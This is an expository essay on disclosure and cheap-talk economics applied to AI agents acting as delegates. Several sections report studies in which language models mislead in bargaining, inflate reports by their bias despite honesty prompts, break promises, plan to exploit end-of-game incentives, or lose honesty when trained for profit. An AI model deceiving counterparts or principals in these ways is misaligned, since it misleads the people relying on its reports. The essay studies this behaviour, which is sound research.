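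The delegate gains from proof on average but not in every case. If 25% of the roof is damaged, the word "medium" brings a repair of 30%, exactly what the delegate wants, while proof brings only 25%. The delegate does better with words than with proof in about 27% of cases. It cannot go back to words in those cases because an owner who knows about the survey will ask why the delegate is not showing it. A roofer deciding in advance would equip his delegate with proof, since this reduces the average loss from 0.018 to 0.0025.

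The delegate is vague because the owner would not believe a precise report, not because it wants to keep the damage secret. Proof helps more when the conflict of interest is larger. At a bias of 0.3, words convey nothing, and proof reduces each side's average loss by 0.083, compared with 0.016 at a bias of 0.05.

### What language models say when lying is free

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) turned this model into a test of honesty. They gave each of eight language models a number between 0 and 1, a bias and the two loss formulas, and asked for one short message to the listener. They tested every language model on the same 200 numbers at each of five levels of bias, and collected 39,569 messages, including those from follow-up tests.

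The score for how informative the messages were runs from 0, when they are unrelated to the number, to 1, when they identify it as precisely as the scale allows. The averages below exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
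| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than any equilibrium allows, but they were not literally truthful. They typically added their bias to the true number and reported the sum. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. With no bias, the reports were exact. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff or stressed that accuracy and honesty were important.

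Whether such a report misleads depends on the listener. Suppose the truth is 0.40 and a model with a bias of 0.12 reports 0.52. A listener who takes the report at face value will act on 0.52, the outcome the bias favors, but one who knows the habit will subtract 0.12 and recover the truth. The listener in this study was a statistical procedure that Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted to the models' messages and the true numbers, so it learned to subtract the bias.

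Vagueness would have been a mistake with a listener like that, because an adviser that reveals everything loses only *b*², while one that reports intervals loses more. The study therefore shows that models say more than the equilibrium allows, but, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show what they would do if vagueness were the better strategy.

Some of the models could have played the equilibrium. When the prompt gave the equilibrium's number of intervals, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have reproduced the formula from their training data instead of deriving it. To test for this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the models an impossible number of intervals for the given bias.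 Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%.

People also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments, including one by Cai and Wang in 2006, in which advisers became less informative as interests diverged but still revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

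Language models are less forthcoming when they bargain. A buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one, so in theory neither should believe what the other says about its limit. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, described earlier, the informed delegates mostly misled without stating outright falsehoods. In one exception, a seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 named a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A second judge model, GLM 5.2, found outright lies more often than GPT-5.2 did, so the line between misleading and lying also depends on the judge. Both judges rated Claude Opus 4.7 the least honest of the five models.

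Despite these tactics, the informed side ended up with the smaller share of the gain. The offers influenced the price more than the messages did. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 bargain through offers alone, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage, while the advantage of uninformed sellers hardly changed.

Promises are cheap talk about the speaker's own future actions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a public promise to keep or break in six standard games. In one of them, each player has five tokens and can contribute any number to a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In a group of three, each token contributed returns only half a token to the player who gave it. A selfish player would therefore break a promise to contribute, so the other players should ignore it.

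The models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When breaking a promise was profitable, they broke it 72.9% of the time if doing so would not harm the group, but only 38.4% of the time if it would. A player that maximized only its own payoff would have broken far more of these promises, so a model's promise carries some information.

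The study's design limits what we can conclude from this about honesty. Shi and colleagues assigned the promises instead of letting the models make their own, and the prompts told the models to maximize their payout. A model may have treated the promise as part of the scenario. That would fit their finding that most models, when they broke a promise, usually did not say so in their written reasoning.

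Sellers have a reason to be honest even when buyers can't check their claims before a sale, because buyers may punish them later. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market, TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Sellers chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise, and the platform fixed the prices. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a high-quality good and $1 for a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality good as high-quality earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers learned the true quality after the purchase and could then give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

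In a single sale with no ratings, every seller would lie, so a buyer should ignore the advertisement. With ratings, sellers were mostly honest, and an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales per run (about 13%) were counterfeit. But when Lei and colleagues questioned the sellers before they acted, every one intended to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter.

In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant, which was $8 for a good advertised as high-quality. A buyer who found the claim false could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the deposit. Like the promise of Grossman's diamond seller to take back an underweight stone, a warrant relies on proof after the sale. If a share *p* of deceived buyers challenge successfully, a false claim with a warrant earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an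 honest high-quality sale when *p* exceeds one quarter. Counterfeit sales fell to 14.0 out of about 462, and buyers and sellers both earned more.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times, and counterfeit sales varied widely between runs. In further tests, where sellers could talk to one another and received messages about financial trouble, counterfeit sales were below 10 per run even without warrants. When the messages described a price war, warrants made little difference, with 8.0 counterfeit sales compared with 9.8.

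### Whether listeners believe too much

In equilibrium, a listener gives each message the weight that the adviser's incentives justify. Human listeners often err in both directions. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted useful information too heavily.

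Miceli-Barone and colleagues had their judge model score how readily the uninformed delegates accepted claims they could not check. A score of 0 means ignoring the other side, 2 means weighing its claims critically and 3 means tending to trust it. When only one side was uninformed, its average score was between 2.25 and 2.69 with each of the five models, which is somewhat too trusting given how misleading the informed side's messages were. When neither side knew the other's limit, the averages fell to between 1.44 and 2.05, although the second judge did not find the same skepticism among sellers.

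This credulity did the delegates little harm, because they still made tough opening offers and got the better deals. It could do more harm against a counterpart trained to exploit it. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as a buyer, it pushed prices down. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the messages, so the buyer was gaining through what it said. A version trained as a seller relied on aggressive offers instead, and under one training method the average price was above what the good was worth to the buyer.

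Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, measured errors in both directions. In their game, MixTalk, one model (the sender) describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another (the listener). Each case has 12 or 24 attributes. Half of them are checkable, but the listener can check only a few per case, and checking reduces its payoff. The sender is rewarded when the listener overestimates certain attributes, but each claim it makes slightly reduces its payoff. It also receives a penalty if the listener catches it lying about a checkable attribute.

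The models best at lying were not the best at detecting lies. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the strongest senders but a weak listener, and Gemini 3 Flash was the reverse. GPT-5 mini was one of the better listeners but also the most suspicious, and a listener this suspicious disregards much of what an honest sender tells it. In the 12-attribute version, GPT-5 mini rejected claims about attributes that made up 56% of the total by importance, including true claims that made up 22% of the total.

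Mahmud and colleagues also compared unverifiable claims with verified ones, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the listener. When the listener could check nothing and the sender could make any claim without penalty, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the listener automatically saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped lying and left out unfavourable attributes instead. The listener's estimates were most accurate with full checking, less accurate with partial checking and least accurate with no checking. The theory predicts this order, but the result comes from a single pair of models.

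Senders still omitted attributes, so proof did not lead to complete unraveling. A fully skeptical listener would assume the worst about anything left out. In the main 12-attribute game, all five models guessed below the prior average for omitted attributes. In the 24-attribute game, where senders omitted more than half of the attributes, weighted by importance, at least three models guessed almost exactly the prior average, as if an omission carried no information. This is not necessarily naive, because the cost of each claim gave senders an innocent reason to leave things out.

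Words can also influence a language model without persuading it of anything. Lorè and colleagues had four small open models play repeated games in pairs, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. The messages were not binding and did not change the game's incentives. Without them, the models switched between their two actions in 63.8% of rounds, often alternating mechanically even when one action was always better. With messages, they switched in only 18.9% of rounds, and their average payoffs rose. A counterpart's change of behaviour after a message therefore does not prove that it believed the message.

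### When a model's honesty could count as evidence

Honesty training could in principle turn a delegate's cheap talk into verifiable disclosure. If a listener were certain that the delegate never says anything false, the listener could treat its word as proof and be skeptical about whatever it left out. The roofer's delegate could then say "40%" without a survey and the owner would believe it, which would benefit both on average.

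Training seems to produce a reluctance to lie that strong enough incentives can overcome. A reluctant liar falls between the two standard approaches that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes, verifiable disclosure and cheap talk. Suppose the roofer's delegate reports a share *r* and suffers an extra loss of *k*(*r* − *s*)² for departing from the true share *s*. It will exaggerate until the added loss outweighs the benefit of a slightly larger repair, which happens at about *b*/*k*, or less for very small shares. With *b* = 0.05 and *k* = 5, it overstates the damage by about one percentage point. An owner who knows both numbers can subtract that point to find the true share, except near the top of the scale, where the delegate exaggerates less because it cannot report more than 100%.

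The owner therefore needs to know how dishonest his adviser is, but doesn't need it to be perfectly honest. Past messages and outcomes can reveal how dishonest it is, as they did for the statistical listener of Hasani Balyani and colleagues. A human adviser who noticed that listeners were discounting his claims would start to exaggerate more. A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt will keep the same bias until somebody changes one of them, so its record may remain a reliable guide for longer.

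The adviser's record has to come from situations with similar incentives. The models in that study were perfectly accurate when they had no bias, but they added the bias as soon as they had one, even when prompted to be honest. A high score on a test of factual accuracy would not have predicted this.

Evidence of an adviser's honesty also has to come from the same system the listener is dealing with. Training Qwen3-8B for profit reduced its honesty score by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, on a scale from 0 to 4. A counterpart that knows only the name of the underlying model cannot tell whether the principal has retrained it or told it to bluff. Attestation could help if it covered both the weights and the instructions, and if the listener had test results for that exact combination.

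Knowing how honest models are on average is not enough to judge a delegate's claims, because principals choose their delegates. Suppose half of all sellers have good products, and half of the available models never lie while the rest always say the product is good. If sellers received models at random, a claim that a product is good would be true two thirds of the time. But sellers with bad products will choose models that lie, so every seller will claim to have a good product, and only half of those claims will be true. If buyers can tell which model they are dealing with, the choice of delegate unravels just as the certificates did, because sellers with good products will choose an honest model and using any other model will count against a seller.

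Even a delegate that is certain to be honest can unknowingly pass on a false inspection report. A roofer can also tell the delegate nothing about the damage, so when the owner asks, it will truthfully say it does not know.

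## An agent that may have no proof, or for whom proof is costly

Unraveling weakens when an agent can honestly say "I don't know", because an agent with bad news can say the same. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts whose release would move their firm's share price but not change its future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that this doubt leads to partial disclosure, since investors cannot tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding something bad. *Test Design* gives an example from academic hiring. A student can keep quiet about a journal's rejection, because employers know that some candidates never submitted a paper or are still waiting for a reply.

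### Hiding among sellers who have no report

Suppose a delegate is selling a used laptop that is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $1,000. If a technician has tested it, the delegate holds a signed report of its exact value, which it can show or withhold. If nobody has tested it, the delegate has no report and cannot prove that it lacks one. Buyers know only the probability *q* that a report exists, and they pay what they expect the laptop to be worth.

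Measure values as fractions of $1,000, and let *s* be the price of a laptop offered without a report. A seller who has a report shows it if the value is above *s* and hides it otherwise. A share 1 − *q* of all sellers have no report, and their laptops are worth ½ on average. A further share *qs* are hiding one, and their laptops are worth *s*/2 on average. Buyers cannot tell these sellers apart, so they pay the average over both groups:

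*s* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *qs* × *s*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qs*]

This rearranges to *qs*² = (1 − *q*)(1 − 2*s*), and the solution is

*s* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

| Chance that a seller has a report | Sellers hide values below | Share of sellers showing no report | Share of sellers hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $414 | 71% | 21% |
| 90% | $240 | 32% | 22% |
| 99% | $91 | 10% | 9% |
| 99.9% | $31 | 3.2% | 3.1% |

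The share of sellers who show no report falls slowly as reports become more common. That share is √(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that a seller has a report, so if one seller in 100 has no report, one in ten will show none. Raising *q* from 50% to 90% does not reduce the number of sellers who hide a report, because more sellers have one to hide.

The average price across all laptops is still $500, so whatever sellers gain by hiding their reports, sellers without reports lose. When 90% of sellers have a report, the other 10% get $240 each for laptops worth $500 on average.

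A seller who hides a report may still produce it later. Suppose a report values a laptop at $200, but buyers who haven't seen it offer $240, so the seller hides it. Buyers then hear that many laptops of this model have a faulty battery, and they cut their offers for untested ones to $150. If the report already covers the battery, the seller now does better by showing it. Buyers learn that the laptop is better than they feared. They also learn that the seller had been withholding the report, a point Jung and Kwon made about managers.

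### When proof has a price

Even a seller who certainly has evidence may withhold it if disclosure is expensive. Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) analysed such costs, which include a certifier's fee and the damage done when competitors learn the same facts.

Suppose every laptop seller has a report and must pay a fee *c* to have it verified for a buyer. If sellers with laptops worth less than *t* stay silent, buyers pay *t*/2 for a laptop without a verified report. A seller whose laptop is worth exactly *t* must be indifferent between verifying and staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. With a fee of $100, laptops worth less than $200 sell without proof for $100 each. The owner of one worth $150 knows that buyers are undervaluing it, but proving its value would leave her with only $50 after the fee. If the fee reaches $500,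 no seller pays for verification.

A small chance that a seller has no evidence leads to more withholding than a small fee does. A fee of $10, or 1% of the highest value, keeps only sellers of the bottom 2% of laptops from disclosing, while a 1% chance that a seller has no report lets those who have one withhold it for the bottom 9%. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) has an equation that covers both obstacles together. With a $100 fee and a 90% chance that the seller has a report, the equation gives a disclosure threshold of $354, compared with $200 for the fee alone and $240 for the chance of having no report alone.

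Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society. In the laptop example, 80% of sellers pay the $100 fee, but the same laptops would be sold without any disclosure. Sellers end up with $420 on average, instead of the $500 they would have had if nobody had disclosed. Each seller who pays gets a better price but lowers the price that sellers get if they disclose nothing. Jovanovic found no case for mandatory disclosure and argued that a government should subsidize sales made without disclosure, though he warned that the results seemed to depend on special features of the model, in particular that sellers cannot lie. The laptop example leaves out any benefit from matching a laptop to the buyer who can use it best, but Jovanovic found that disclosure was excessive whether or not the information was of purely private value.

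Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure remains possible when proof is costly, as long as the cost never exceeds the value of what the sender has to show. Suppose verification costs 10% of a laptop's value instead of a flat $100. Every seller then keeps 90% of the value by proving it, so unraveling is complete, just as it is when proof is free. Disclosure can also be complete when disastrous outcomes are common enough, because silence then looks so bad that even a firm with poor news will pay to prove that its situation is not disastrous.

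Bertomeu and colleagues treat missing evidence and costly evidence as one obstacle, a disclosure cost that only the sender knows. If the cost is the same for everyone, their model reduces to that of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If it is either zero or infinite, the model reduces to Dye's, because a sender with an infinite cost never discloses, just like one without evidence. Between these extremes, some senders with bad news disclose because their cost is low, while some with good news do not. This fits the behaviour of companies better than a strict threshold does. Using 19,060 yearly observations of firms that could issue earnings forecasts, Bertomeu and colleagues estimate an average cost of 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a spread of 4.0. Those figures imply that the cost is negative in about a third of cases, meaning that the firm gains from disclosing for some other reason, such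 as avoiding a lawsuit. The estimates assume that a firm's costs are unrelated to its news, and they change if that is wrong.

The computing time an AI delegate needs to prove something ranges from milliseconds for a cap on an order to many minutes for a single run of a language model. If these models apply to delegates, we should expect almost complete disclosure of simple numerical facts and little disclosure of how a model reasoned. Counterparts would also need to know what proof costs. Bertomeu and colleagues find that when costs are already low or very uncertain, more uncertainty about them reduces disclosure.

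### When somebody else may also have evidence

A buyer whose seller stays silent might hope to learn the information from someone else. Milgrom and Roberts found that rival senders can protect a naive receiver, but disclosure costs complicate this. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies senders who each have their own imperfect evidence, or none. Adding a second sender does not change what the first discloses if disclosure is free, but if it is costly, each sender discloses less when the other discloses more.

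A simplified version of the laptop example shows why. Every seller has a report and verification costs $100, but half the time a repair shop tells the buyer the laptop's exact value, whether or not the seller discloses. A silent seller then gets the true value if the shop reports it, and otherwise gets the price buyers pay when they have no report. Paying the fee therefore raises the seller's price only half the time, so the value above which sellers disclose doubles from $200 to $400. The buyer learns the value of some cheap laptops from the shop, but loses the sellers' reports on all laptops worth between $200 and $400. The average squared error of the buyer's estimates is four times what it was without the shop.

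Kartik and colleagues prove that a second sender can leave the receiver worse off in this way even when the two senders want opposite things. The effect reverses when concealment costs money, as it did for Honda in January 2015, when US regulators fined the company $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Under such penalties, each sender discloses more when others may reveal the truth. A platform for AI agents that wanted several sources to reinforce one another would therefore do well to make verification nearly free and penalize delegates caught withholding information. This recommendation extends the theory, and nobody has tested it on such a platform.

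### An audience whose tastes are unknown

The sellers discussed so far know what buyers want, but Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, consider a sender who doesn't know what its audience wants. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Silence is Safest*, gives the example of a politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns. Some voters would like to see a high income, as a sign of success, while others would prefer a low income, which would excuse the low taxes he is known to have paid.

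Uncertainty about the audience can stop unraveling only if the sender also dislikes risk. Suppose a financial adviser's boldness is a number from 0 to 10. A bold client will pay her $100 times that number, and a cautious client will pay $100 times the difference between 10 and that number. She thinks the two kinds of client are equally likely. If her boldness is 9 and she proves it, she gets either $900 or $100. If she says nothing, and clients take silence to mean that she is either very bold or very cautious, both kinds of client expect a match worth $500 on average. They may pay a little less, say $450, because they dislike uncertainty too.

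An adviser who cares only about her average income will disclose, because disclosing brings her 5 on average and silence brings 4.5. But if her satisfaction grows with the square root of her income, a gamble between 9 and 1 is worth only a certain 4 to her, so she stays silent. An adviser with a boldness of 7 faces a milder gamble, between 7 and 3, which is worth about 4.8 to her, so she discloses. Advisers at both extremes therefore stay silent while those in the middle disclose, whereas in the laptop examples only sellers with the least valuable laptops hid their reports.

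Bond and Zeng cite some supporting evidence. Luca and Smith found that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and another study found that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings do not display them. These patterns fit the theory, but also the earlier explanation that the very best stay silent to stand apart from the middle.

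The remedy in this case is to find out who is asking. Bond and Zeng argue that firms disclose less when regulations require any disclosure to be fully public, because they can no longer address one audience at a time. A delegate could learn what a single counterpart wants and then show a credential only to that counterpart, which should restore unraveling. A delegate has more reason to stay silent if it deals with anonymous agents or expects its counterparts to pass on what they learn.

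### Evidence with a date on it

Evidence can become outdated, and a receiver may be unsure whether a document is recent. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models a condition that switches at random between good and bad. At some unknown date, the sender privately receives one piece of evidence about the condition on that date, then decides whether and when to show it.

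Suppose a supplier's factory switches between good and bad condition once every ten months on average. The chance that the factory is in good condition is 91% a month after a good inspection and 55% after a year. After a bad inspection, it is 9% after a month and 45% after a year. If the inspection report carries a verifiable date, the supplier shows a good report at once, because buyers will discount it for its age and waiting gains nothing. The supplier withholds a bad report until it is old enough that showing it makes buyers no more pessimistic than silence would. Showing it also ends their suspicion that the supplier is hiding something worse.

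If reports are undated, the supplier can pass off an old good report as a new one. Kolb and Zhou show that if buyers start out optimistic enough and the supplier is patient enough, it will sometimes hold back even good evidence. In the case they work out fully, where a bad condition is permanent, the supplier first stockpiles good evidence, then releases it at random times, and finally discloses it immediately. When the condition can recover and the supplier is impatient, it releases undated bad evidence in occasional bursts, and the delays can be very long.

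Kolb and Zhou give digital forensic logs as an example of evidence that often bears a verifiable date. A delegate's log could also provide dated evidence if it recorded both when a document was produced and when the delegate received it. But certifying the date may be costly. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers senders whose only secret is the age of an otherwise exact observation. The older an observation is, the less an extra day affects its value. Any positive certification cost therefore rules out full disclosure, so senders with fresh observations certify them while those with stale ones pool.

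### Proving that there is nothing more to show

Dye's argument assumes that people cannot prove their own ignorance, but an AI delegate might be able to. If it runs in a trusted execution environment and keeps a complete log of everything it has received, an attestation could show that no test report for the laptop ever reached it. None of the models above includes such an agent, but their logic suggests that every delegate able to prove it has no report would do so. When 90% of sellers have reports, that proof raises the laptop's price from $240 to $500. Buyers would then know that any seller who proved neither the laptop's value nor the absence of a report was hiding one, and the remaining nondisclosure would unravel.

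The log has to be complete from the start. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Shaofei Jiang, 2019) describes a hedge fund that trades its own money before it opens to outside investors. The manager chooses how far back the published record goes, and investors do not know when trading began, so they cannot rule out an earlier run of losses however long the record is. Suppose the weekly returns were low, high, low, high, high. The last two weeks and the last four weeks both contain two more high returns than low ones, so the two records look equally good at face value. In equilibrium the manager shows at least four weeks, because managers of younger funds could not have done so. A delegate can avoid the problem if the attested program numbers every entry from the moment it first runs.

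Even a complete log covers only one agent. The report may be in the principal's email, or in the memory of another copy of the agent that the principal decided not to use.

### A delegate kept in the dark

A principal can exploit this gap by reading the report herself and passing it to her delegate only if it is good. If it is bad, the delegate can prove that it has never seen a report. A buyer who knows that she can do this will learn nothing from the empty log.

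Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, explain when a claim of ignorance is believable. They found that a seller who can choose whether to test her product will decline to test only if disclosing the results is mandatory. The laptop example shows why. Suppose testing is free, disclosure is voluntary and buyers pay $500 for any laptop without a report. A seller could test in secret and show the result only if the laptop was worth more than $500. She would get $750 on average in the good half of cases and $500 in the rest, or $625 overall. Every seller would therefore test, so buyers would be wrong to pay $500 for a laptop without a report, and unraveling would follow. If the law forces anyone who tests to publish the result, sellers can't test in secret. A seller without a report is then ignorant of her laptop's quality, buyers pay her $500, and she gains nothing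 on average from testing.

By the same reasoning, a delegate's ignorance is a good excuse for not disclosing only if its principal did not read the documents before choosing which to withhold. But the excuse can work without a guarantee of this if enough principals have innocent reasons for telling their delegates little. Some will keep all documents away from an agent that bargains with strangers because they fear leaks through prompt injection. If 10% of principals do this whatever the documents contain, and the rest all have reports, the laptop formula applies again with *q* = 0.9. Principals with laptops worth less than $240 will also keep their delegates ignorant, and the other side will be unable to distinguish them from the cautious principals.

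Logs can also make deliberate ignorance easier to sustain. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) compare a receiver who sees how the sender gathered evidence with one who does not, and find that the receiver always prefers not to see. A likely reason is that a sender whose investigation is visible can openly choose to learn little, whereas one who investigates in private is tempted to learn more and cannot convince the receiver that she hasn't. A complete, attested log of a delegate's searches would make the investigation visible, because it would also reveal which searches the delegate never ran. They also find that the receiver does best when certification is costly for the sender, unlike in models where the sender already has the evidence.

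Disclosure also depends on the form of the evidence. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a sender and receiver who start out equally uninformed, but the sender can learn privately before communicating. It identifies kinds of evidence that lead the sender to learn everything and reveal it all.

For delegates, the most direct solution may be to bypass the principal. If technicians filed every laptop report in a public registry under the laptop's serial number, the seller's delegate could query the registry over an authenticated connection and prove either what the report contained or that none had been filed. The buyer's delegate could also run the query. Neither delegate could rule out a test by a technician who didn't file a report.

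## An applicant who only has to reach a threshold

A sender has an excuse for silence when evidence is missing or takes money or effort to provide. But when the receiver has only a few possible responses, information can stay hidden even if every sender has complete evidence and can prove any true statement without expense or effort. A club, for example, can only admit or reject an applicant, whereas a buyer can pay slightly more for a slightly better laptop.

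### Why the strongest applicants can stay vague

Suppose several companies run a joint venture in which their AI agents share work, and another agent applies to join. The applicant's reliability is the share of tasks it completes correctly, and the venture considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The applicant knows its own reliability and can use an attested test log to prove any true statement about that reliability. The venture gains *r* − 0.6 from admitting an agent with reliability *r*, so it admits the applicant if its expected reliability is at least 0.6. The applicant cares only about being admitted.

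Without evidence, the venture would expect a reliability of 0.5 and reject everyone. If all applicants proved their exact reliability, it would admit the 40% above the threshold.

Now suppose that every applicant with reliability above 0.2 proves only that its reliability is at least 0.2. The average reliability in this group is 0.6, halfway between 0.2 and 1, so the venture is barely willing to admit them all. The share of applicants admitted doubles to 80%.

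No applicant can gain by disclosing more. An applicant with a reliability of 0.95 is already accepted, so a more precise proof would not help it. One at 0.3 would be rejected if it proved its exact reliability. One at 0.1 cannot prove "at least 0.2". It could prove "at least 0.1" or "at most 0.5", but no applicant is expected to send those messages, and a venture with skeptical beliefs will reject one that does.

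Unlike the best seller in a silent group, the agent at 0.95 has no reason to stand out, because it gains nothing from being thought better once it is over the threshold. Its vagueness lets in weaker applicants, which harms the venture but not the agent.

No arrangement could get more than 80% of applicants admitted. The venture will admit a group only if its average reliability is at least 0.6, and the top 80% is the largest group that meets this condition. This is true even if applicants can commit to a disclosure rule before they learn their reliability, a benchmark economists call information design.

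### Full disclosure is an equilibrium too

Suppose instead that the venture assumes the lowest reliability consistent with any vague proof. It reads "at least 0.2" as 0.2 and rejects the applicant. An agent at 0.7 then has to prove either its exact reliability or that it is above 0.6. An agent at 0.5 cannot get in, because any true statement it makes is consistent with a reliability of 0.5 or lower. The venture admits 40% of applicants, and nothing that happens contradicts its beliefs.

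Both patterns are equilibria, and there are many others. The table gives four, with the venture's gain averaged over all applicants, including those it rejects.

| What admitted applicants prove | Share admitted | Their average reliability | Venture's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 | 0 |
| At least 0.4 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Their exact reliability, if it is 0.6 or more | 40% | 0.80 | 0.08 |
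| Either below 0.153 or at least 0.6 | 55% | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last row, the venture admits the worst 15% of applicants and rejects better ones. An agent with a reliability of 0.5 cannot prove that it belongs to the admitted group, and proving its true reliability would not help it. The arrangement is bizarre, but no applicant can do better by acting differently.

A theorem by Titova and Zhang covers all four rows. It applies when the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions and the sender always prefers actions higher on the list. An outcome that assigns one definite action to each type is an equilibrium outcome if no type does worse than it would by revealing itself fully, and if the receiver is willing to take each action knowing only which types receive it. In the joint venture, the admitted group can therefore be any group that includes everyone above 0.6 and averages at least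 0.6.

Because there is more than one equilibrium, Grossman's conclusion that free disclosure makes disclosure laws unnecessary is weaker. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) point out in *Withholding Verifiable Information* that voluntary disclosure may not produce a fully revealing equilibrium even when one exists. A mandatory disclosure rule can therefore still help the receiver a great deal. In the example, it could raise the venture's average gain from 0 to 0.08.

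### More responses, fewer types

Adding a few more responses does not restore unraveling. Shishkin and colleagues study receivers who choose among any finite number of actions according to the expected type. Full disclosure is the worst equilibrium for the sender, and there is always a better one. A better equilibrium can be built from full disclosure by letting a few of the worst types join the group that gets the best response. If few enough join, the receiver still gives that group the best response. The sender's average payoff can also take any value between its payoffs in the worst and best equilibria.

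Their main example is a seller whose product has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The buyer takes the product alone if she expects a quality of at least 0.5, and adds an accessory if she expects at least 0.75. The seller earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from the bundle of both. Full disclosure would earn him 0.375 on average, but his best equilibrium earns 0.5625. In that equilibrium, he sells the bundle when quality is above 0.6875 or between 0.25 and 0.3125, and sells the product alone when quality is between 0.3125 and 0.6875. Including the low-quality products brings the average quality of products sold in the bundle down to exactly 0.75.

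With three responses, the seller may also earn more by committing to a plan in advance than he can in any equilibrium without commitment. If the product alone earns 0.6, the best such plan sells only the product for some qualities as high as 0.83. A seller who learned that his quality was 0.8 would abandon this plan, prove his quality and sell the bundle. In this example, his average profit falls only slightly without commitment, from 0.6125 under the plan to 0.609 in the best equilibrium. With only two responses there is no such loss, because a plan can maximize the number of yeses without denying one to any type that could get it by disclosing.

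The number of types also matters. Titova and Zhang use an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow in which a prosecutor wants a conviction, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who could commit in advance would present three sevenths of the innocent defendants in the same way as the guilty and win convictions in 60% of cases. Without commitment, he would want to do the same for every innocent defendant, so the judge would stop believing him and he would win only the 30% of cases in which he can prove guilt.

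If reliability is measured on a continuous scale, the line between admitted and rejected applicants can fall at exactly 0.2. If agents instead received one of a few grades, the line might have to fall in the middle of a grade, and applicants could lose places as a result. Under mild conditions, this loss is no larger than the share of applicants with that grade. Random labels, such as a random serial number on every test log, can remove the loss entirely. Applicants with the borderline grade could then pool with better ones only if their serial number was below some cutoff, and they could use the log to prove that it was.

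### When the receiver can adjust freely

The applicant can stay vague because the venture's response is coarse. Ali and colleagues examine the opposite case, in which the receiver can adjust its response so finely that a fully revealed sender gains nothing from the deal. They find that the two sides can reach almost the same set of average payoffs through voluntary disclosure as they could if the sender committed in advance to a way of revealing information. For any pair of payoffs possible with commitment, voluntary disclosure has an equilibrium with payoffs as close to that pair as one likes.

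The theorem assumes two economic conditions. First, the sender must never do strictly better by revealing its type completely than by leaving the receiver uncertain in any way that still allows for the true type. Second, every message must have a worst-case type, meaning that every sender who could send the message would rather be treated as its true type than as the worst-case type. The receiver can then deter unexpected messages by attributing them to the worst-case type. A further technical condition ensures that beliefs can change slightly without changing the receiver's response much.

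One application is negotiation over policy. Suppose the status quo is 0 and a committee's ideal policy is 3. The committee can only accept or reject a proposal, and the proposer wants the number to be as high as possible. If the committee proves that its ideal is 3, the proposer will ask for 6, which is as far from 3 as the status quo is, so the committee gains nothing. If it proves only that its ideal lies between 2 and 4, and the proposer considers every value in that range equally likely and values each step upwards equally, the best proposal is 4, which is much closer to the committee's ideal. Ali and colleagues conclude that hard evidence can empower the sender (here, the committee) when the receiver (the proposer) holds the bargaining power.

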